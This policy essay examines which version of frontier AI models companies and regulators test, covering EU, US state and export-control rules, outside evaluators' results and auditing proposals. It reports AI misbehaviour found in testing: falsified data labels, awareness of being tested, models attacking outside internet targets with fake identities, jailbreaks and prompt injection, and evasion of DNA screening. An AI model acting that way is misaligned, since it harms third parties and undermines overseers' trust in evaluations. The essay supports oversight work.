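METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. It did not list xAI among them. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the policy that METR had reviewed.

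A company that promises to draw out a model's full capabilities will struggle to defend a test in which the model mostly refuses, though the promise doesn't settle which version to test. The way the company words its thresholds can also help settle that.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, in the edition METR quotes, are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A low score with the classifiers on therefore can't show that a model is below a threshold. Google DeepMind could still test the released model with its classifiers off, if the model's refusals didn't interfere with the test.

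Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, and promises to stop development if the model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Applying this rule requires testing both what the model can do and whether the planned safeguards would contain the risk.

In Microsoft's policy, the lowest risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about attacks with these weapons. Read literally, this would put a very capable model at the lowest level if it refused every question. Microsoft's separate commitment to full elicitation should prevent that result, but an evaluator would have to know which part of the policy takes priority.

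xAI's policy relies more on numerical limits. In its August 2025 edition, the limit for release was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is a test of protection, and it only makes sense on a version with its safeguards on. A model can pass by refusing, however much it knows. xAI also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so the commitment is weak even for the version it does cover.

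Vague testing rules are common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against a set of criteria, and the median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A policy combining the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored only 39%. The study also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

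### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

Of the legal texts, the code's safety and security chapter has the most detailed rules on which version to test. Companies that sign agree to use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, including when the model might be sandbagging. The suggested methods include fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power. Testers must match the skill of the attackers the company is worried about, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in use.

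After a release, the companies also have to give independent evaluators free access to two versions. One is the version on the market that is most capable in the relevant area of risk. The other is the corresponding version with the "fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only version if there is one.

For hacking with Mythos 5.2, the version on the market would presumably be the one with Specialized Access, if Anthropic offers it in the EU. Evaluators could test that version to find out what the most trusted customers can do, and the helpful-only version to find out how much ability the remaining refusals hide. Under the code, evaluators therefore don't have to choose between the least restricted released version and one that no customer has.

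The access rule has two exceptions. A company that has never made a helpful-only version doesn't have to create one, and can provide the least protected version it already has. The rule also doesn't apply to a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed under the code's conditions.

The code also requires companies to sort models into risk tiers. As METR quotes it, companies must define the tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. Adding a classifier should therefore not by itself lower a model's tier.

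A restricted release in the EU would probably count as putting the model on the market. Under the AI Act, that means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying a model to a few European banks could be enough.

It is less clear whether the code applies to models available only outside the EU. In April 2026, Anthropic was discussing its cybersecurity models with the European Commission, although it did not yet offer them in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, who told reporters that the code includes a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". If the Commission holds to that view, a company can't avoid the duty by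 keeping its least restricted version out of Europe. But Regnier's statement carries much less weight than a formal decision.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the clearest definition of a release. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. One vetted customer is enough, so a release like that of Mythos Preview, which the public never got, counts as deployment.

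California law doesn't count a model as "deployed" when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate it. This sensibly lets a developer share an unfinished model with outside testers before publishing its safety report. The exception probably also covers the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models, so the least protected version that outsiders can use may not count as "deployed".

SB 53 doesn't specify which version developers must test. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "capabilities" suggests that safeguards shouldn't distort the results, but the developer chooses the test method.

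A developer also has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably wouldn't need separate reports, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the two share the same weights. Switching off a separate classifier arguably doesn't modify the model. The case for a separate report is stronger for GPT-5.5-Cyber, because OpenAI gave it extra training.

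The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so it matters which document a company chooses. OpenAI chose its *Frontier Governance Framework* and kept the Preparedness Framework as a statement of its own approach. The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has "deployed externally" and some internal use. In it, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations and treats their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the framework's account of how OpenAI assesses risk omits the rule about negligible refusals.

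The strongest company commitment on which version to test is therefore in a voluntary document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would break it by testing only a model that often refused. It would be harder for California to show that OpenAI had broken the governance framework, although the state could argue that such a test was not state of the art.

Anthropic has divided its documents in the same way. It uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The old rule about testing models without harmlessness training came from the policy, but restoring it would matter more in the compliance framework.

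New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have counted a model as deployed once a developer made it available to "one or more third parties". It would also have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could misuse or modify a model in a way that increases the danger. Testing only the public version would have been a poor way to meet that requirement, because someone who stole the model could modify it too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

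Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could catch changes made after a model's launch report is published, such as a new access tier or a looser classifier, if the auditor gets a full list of versions.

### The US government measures of June 2026

The most forceful government action on particular versions was an export-control order, issued outside these laws after the Amazon report. On 12 June 2026, the order barred foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

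Amazon's finding was about the public version. Mythos 5's users in cyberdefence didn't face the cyber classifiers, so a way around them gave those users nothing new. It would make sense for the order to cover both versions if the government was worried about the underlying model's abilities. But the order left out Mythos Preview, so for almost three weeks some organisations kept a less restricted model while ordinary customers couldn't use Fable 5 even with all its safeguards on.

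Anthropic returned Fable 5, the public version, on 1 July with a new classifier as a safeguard, 19 days after the suspension began, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the restricted version, only to a smaller group of users, all of them US organisations that the government had approved.

That month, OpenAI also limited the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not yet generally available. It did so at the government's request, not under an export-control order.

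The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted after the dispute has five levels. One of its examples, according to SecurityBrief UK, is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it was public would have given attackers a major advantage. The same help would give them no advantage now, because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

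A government using this scale would need to know what a jailbroken public version can do and what attackers can already do without it. A test of the restricted version would show the most a jailbreak could add, but not how much a particular jailbreak adds.

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's main policies with the EU code and California's law.

| Text | Which version must the developer test? | Does release to a few vetted users count? |
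| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | One that almost never refuses the test questions | Apparently yes, as an external deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Silent in its account of risk assessment | Apparently yes, as an external deployment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Silent | Unclear, because "publicly deployed" has no definition |
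| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | None named for the company's own tests, but elicitation must match likely attackers; outside evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the one with the fewest mitigations | Probably, if the company supplies it commercially in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Silent | Yes, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model |

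## Which version do outside auditors get to test?

Under the EU code of practice, independent evaluators should get both the most capable version of a model on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. In the tests they published in 2026, outside bodies usually had a version close to the one with the fewest safeguards, often before release and for only a few days. Such a version is suitable for measuring ability, but readers can learn much less from these tests about the versions vetted customers use, or about how well the developer controls who gets them.

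The table covers five of the tests. The hacking results for Astra come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI summarises the work of SecureBio and of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Anthropic published METR's statement on Mythos 5 in June.

| Tester and subject | Version supplied | Main finding | What the tester could not establish |
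| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards disabled | Both broke into the test network in every completed run | Whether they could do it against active defenders |
| Irregular, hacking by GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards not stated | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Any successful attack on a fully hardened target |
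| SecureBio, biology with GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded configurations | Its highest score yet on a virology test | Whether a plan to evade DNA screening would work in practice |
| Apollo Research, deception by GPT-6 Astra | Near-final version, for three days | False data labels in 0.17% of runs | Whether the low rate is evidence of good behaviour |
| METR, AI research by Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, on 38 hard software tasks | Full automation of AI research still unlikely | An upper limit on the model's ability |

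### A network with no planted way in

The institute's researchers built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike in their earlier networks, they left no weak route for models to find, and security experts reviewed the design.

Thesis9's explainer on the test, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small number, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is probably higher than that.

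The AI Security Institute says its results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) don't describe the public version, but it is less clear about which version it tested. The abstract says "cyber safeguards disabled", which could mean a model with its classifiers off and its refusal training intact, or a helpful-only model. Thesis9 takes the phrase to mean that neither the training nor the filters interfered with the tests, and adds that, according to OpenAI, the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

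The difference hardly matters for the two Astra models, because they succeeded anyway. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, since some of its failures could have been refusals. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to know what a Daybreak Red customer, whose version can still refuse some requests, could do. Repeating a few of the runs through a Daybreak Red account would answer the question.

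The network had automated defences but nobody watching it, so the institute couldn't tell whether the models would have escaped notice or done real damage. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network.

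None of this makes the result an upper limit. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling".

Running the test was cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, so a dozen runs cost around $2,000. But building the network took five months, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it. Few outside testers could spend that long on a test that may stop distinguishing between the best models within a day.

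The AI Security Institute hasn't yet published Zero Energy results for Anthropic's models, so Mythos 5 can't be compared with Astra on that test. In April, the institute reported that Mythos Preview completed an easier simulated attack, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 is newer, so those figures are at best a rough minimum for it.

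### The danger of testing an unprotected version

Mythos 5 was one of the models that acted against real targets on the internet during the institute's July runs. These runs are better evidence of the risks of testing than of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Afterwards it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its testing around 1 October.

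For Zero Energy, the institute kept internet access off throughout. That was sensible, but a real attacker would use the internet, for example to look up a published flaw in a particular piece of software. A safer test can therefore understate a model's ability. The models succeeded anyway, so the restriction mattered little here. If a model had failed, the missing internet access might have been the reason.

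The pause may also have caused a delay. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, while the institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold, and the Zero Energy results came out almost three months later. A developer that relies on a single outside tester risks having no outside results at launch. For Astra, OpenAI had also brought in Irregular, a security company.

### What Irregular left out

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model is given a goal, such as running code on a particular device, and has to work out how to achieve it.

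| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only a rough guide. The overall improvement is still large. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and another in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular left out the technical details because people may still be running the vulnerable software. This seems right, since readers can judge how serious the finding is without instructions for repeating it.

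Leaving the safeguards out of the description is harder to justify. Irregular's "Testing Configuration" section describes its three sets of tests but not which safeguards were on, how long Irregular had the model or how much computing power it used. The classifiers were presumably off, because Astra completes very few requests for exploits with its default safeguards.

It is harder to guess whether Astra still refused some of the work. On a set of shorter tasks, it scored 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. At evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Astra may be no better than Sol at evasion, or refusal training may discourage evasion more than ordinary bug-finding. Irregular could settle this by publishing the number of refusals.

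The missing settings also make it hard to compare Irregular's conclusions with those of others. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, partly because its own experts got the model to break into a well-protected browser. The institute thinks its results support that rating. All three could be right, because the targets differed and perhaps the budgets did too, but explaining why the results differ requires knowing the settings Irregular used.

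### Biology tests with both kinds of version

SecureBio got a wider range of versions than the other testers. OpenAI switched off the production classifiers for SecureBio's ability tests. The published scores still come from two different models, which is easy to miss.

The question-based scores come from the ordinary pre-release Astra and leave out any question it refused. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio has recorded, but its 61.6% on World-Class Bio was below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. Astra may know less than Sol in some areas, or it may have refused the questions it would have answered best. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra that could have resolved this doubt, but OpenAI's summary gives no helpful-only scores for these tests.

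SecureBio did use the helpful-only model for longer tasks. Astra reached 83% of the published performance when rebuilding biological AI models from papers, compared with 69% for Sol. In a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, the helpful-only versions of the two models had almost the same average score, at 0.728 and 0.726. But Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that got full marks for both strategy and success at evasion. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method was efficient and reliable, so they couldn't say whether it would work in practice.

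Settling that doubt would mean trying the method, which could create the danger SecureBio is trying to measure. A more acceptable check would be for DNA suppliers to run the designs through their screening software without making the DNA. The results could go to the developer, the suppliers and a government body, with only the score made public.

OpenAI's summary of these capability tests also has no results for the two safeguarded configurations. Those results would help readers work out how much of the tested capability an ordinary user could access.

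SecureBio's earlier reports show that a tester may have only about a week with a model. SecureBio had access to two pre-release GPT-5.5 models from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological content filtering off. Its next report, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, covers a model "stated to be the representative launch candidate" and a helpful-only copy of it. SecureBio had to rely on the developer's statement that the first of these was the model the public would get.

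An auditor could check that claim with fairly little effort. Before launch, the developer could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the weights it had supplied, and after launch let the auditor confirm that the public service was using weights with the same fingerprint. This wouldn't reveal the weights. But the fingerprint wouldn't cover the classifiers, which the developer can change separately, so the auditor would also need to rerun some harmful requests on the public version.

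SecureBio says it follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, along with its own rules, and that it has published reports on pre-release models independently of their developers. Independent publication makes it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome result. But the developer still decides who gets early access to its next model, so a small nonprofit may be reluctant to offend it.

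### Seeing how the model reasons

When auditors test a model's own conduct, access to the reasoning behind its actions is more useful than a version without safeguards.

Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

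The UK institute ran into the same problem when it gave Astra hard simulated hacking tasks in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. With clearer instructions to stay off the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Everything outside the model was simulated, and Astra often suspected this. The institute couldn't tell how much that suspicion explained the attacks, and was running more experiments to find out.

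The institute also had trouble seeing Astra's reasoning. The customer interface supplies summaries of it, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. The institute did not have time to finish testing whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving on long tasks. A few more weeks with the full reasoning might have helped it more than a version with one more safeguard removed.

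Some outside tests need the safeguards on. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled. It estimated that someone who tried each kind of attack 15 times would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same test on an unprotected version would have shown little about the risk to an ordinary user.

### What METR read that the public did not

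METR's reviews of companies' risk reports are closer to audits than any of these tests, because METR examines the company's argument and evidence as well as its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR also commented on the redactions. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research, one from before Anthropic agreed to change the report and one from after, so readers could see what the review had changed.

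METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. This gives outsiders a good reason to trust the public version of the report.

METR could offer less reassurance in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

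After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its overall verdict stayed the same, but someone reading only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. That matters for the restricted versions, because monitoring is one of the main protections left when the classifiers are off. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but it could still let METR say, for each redaction, whether the missing material made the company's case look stronger or weaker.

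METR's argument also depends on the model's limited ability, so it can fail with the next model. At the report's cut-off date of 15 July, Anthropic's strongest model was already one slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Only Anthropic's staff could use it, so an auditor who could test only released versions would have missed it.

### What an audit adds to a test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller audit, in which auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need non-public information, such as how the company trained the model, how it makes safety decisions and what its staff say in interviews.

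Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best that anyone does now, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. The fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

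Giving a tester a helpful-only model doesn't by itself raise an audit from the first level to the second. The tester can measure the model's ability better, but still depends on the company for all information about who uses the model and how. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from examining one part. For example, no amount of testing on Fable or Mythos would have revealed that the biology classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

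An auditor would have to start from the computers that run the model to find a gap like that. Those computers hold a record of which settings apply to each account, including accounts for staff, contractors and testers. The auditor could compare that record with the company's list of people it says it approved. Any account in the record whose user isn't on the list needs an explanation.

Checking whether each approval was justified takes longer, so the auditor would probably use a sample. Suppose a developer has granted 10,000 exemptions and 1% should not have been approved. Anthropic allowed one life-science company that many exemptions. A random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistaken approvals. If two of the 10,000 exemptions belonged to people planning harm, the same sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of those. Sampling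 can therefore reveal careless vetting, but it will usually miss attackers when there are very few of them.

For the rare attacker, the auditor has to test the controls directly. With permission from a few senior people at the company, it could apply for trusted access under a false identity, or use an approved account in a way that should make the account look stolen. To test the logging, it could send a harmless request designed to trigger an alarm, then check whether the request was logged and how long staff took to react. This test would have caught the missing logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms. It is even more useful where customers have zero data retention, because the auditor can't search their old conversations.

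An audit of these controls can go out of date within weeks, as OpenAI's changes to Daybreak Blue showed. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when they change. Software could detect changes in settings, and human auditors could return after larger events such as a new model or a serious incident. For a trusted access programme, the conditions might include the list of tiers, the classifier settings and the maximum number of users.

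Deep access also creates risks. Some of the people who used Mythos Preview without permission got in through a contractor, and an auditor would also be an outsider with special access. It would be safer to keep the unprotected model on the developer's computers and let the auditor send it tasks from there. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Full reports could go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else.

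The harder problem is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it and can choose another one next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models or might sell such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, though their criticism of the present system may still be right. In most of the tests above, the developer supplied the model, and often it also set the deadline and published the summary.

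The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could put some of this into practice if auditors can examine customer exemptions as well as models.

### Who can audit a government's version?

Outside testing is hardest for the models that governments use on secret networks. SecureBio or Irregular could test the same weights on ordinary tasks if the developer agreed. Without security clearance, they couldn't see the documents and tools an agency gives the model, and they might not be allowed to know which refusals the developer had relaxed.

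The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate to help. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 in June 2026. But in 2025 the department gave the center the job of leading *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks. Testing a model in classified use would require the agency using it or another body with the right clearances. The US government also has several interests, because it buys these models, helps decide who else can have the restricted ones and tests their safeguards.

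The UK has a milder form of the same problem. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, that department and the National Cyber Security Centre also run a joint centre that is exploring how to use frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. Testers can learn from colleagues how defenders use the models, but the institute would be checking a project of its own department. For a deployment that could do serious harm, the final check should come from outside the department, perhaps from a parliamentary committee with security-cleared staff and technical advisers. In the US, an agency's inspector general could do the same job.

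The developer may not be able to fill the gap. Anthropic says it sees much less of what happens at its customers than inside the company, which weakens its monitoring and makes good tests harder to design. If it doesn't know what documents an analyst gives the model, or who acts on the answer, it has to guess in what situations the model might do harm.

An agency could help without revealing its secrets by writing imitation tasks with invented documents but the same tools, permissions and chain of approval as the real work. The developer and an outside tester would run the model on those tasks in the open. Cleared staff would then run the same tasks on the secret network, with the agency's own settings, and report whether the results differed. A difference would suggest that the settings had changed the model's behaviour in a way the open test had missed. Neither test would catch a failure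 that depends on the real documents, so the agency's own staff would still need to review a sample of the live work.
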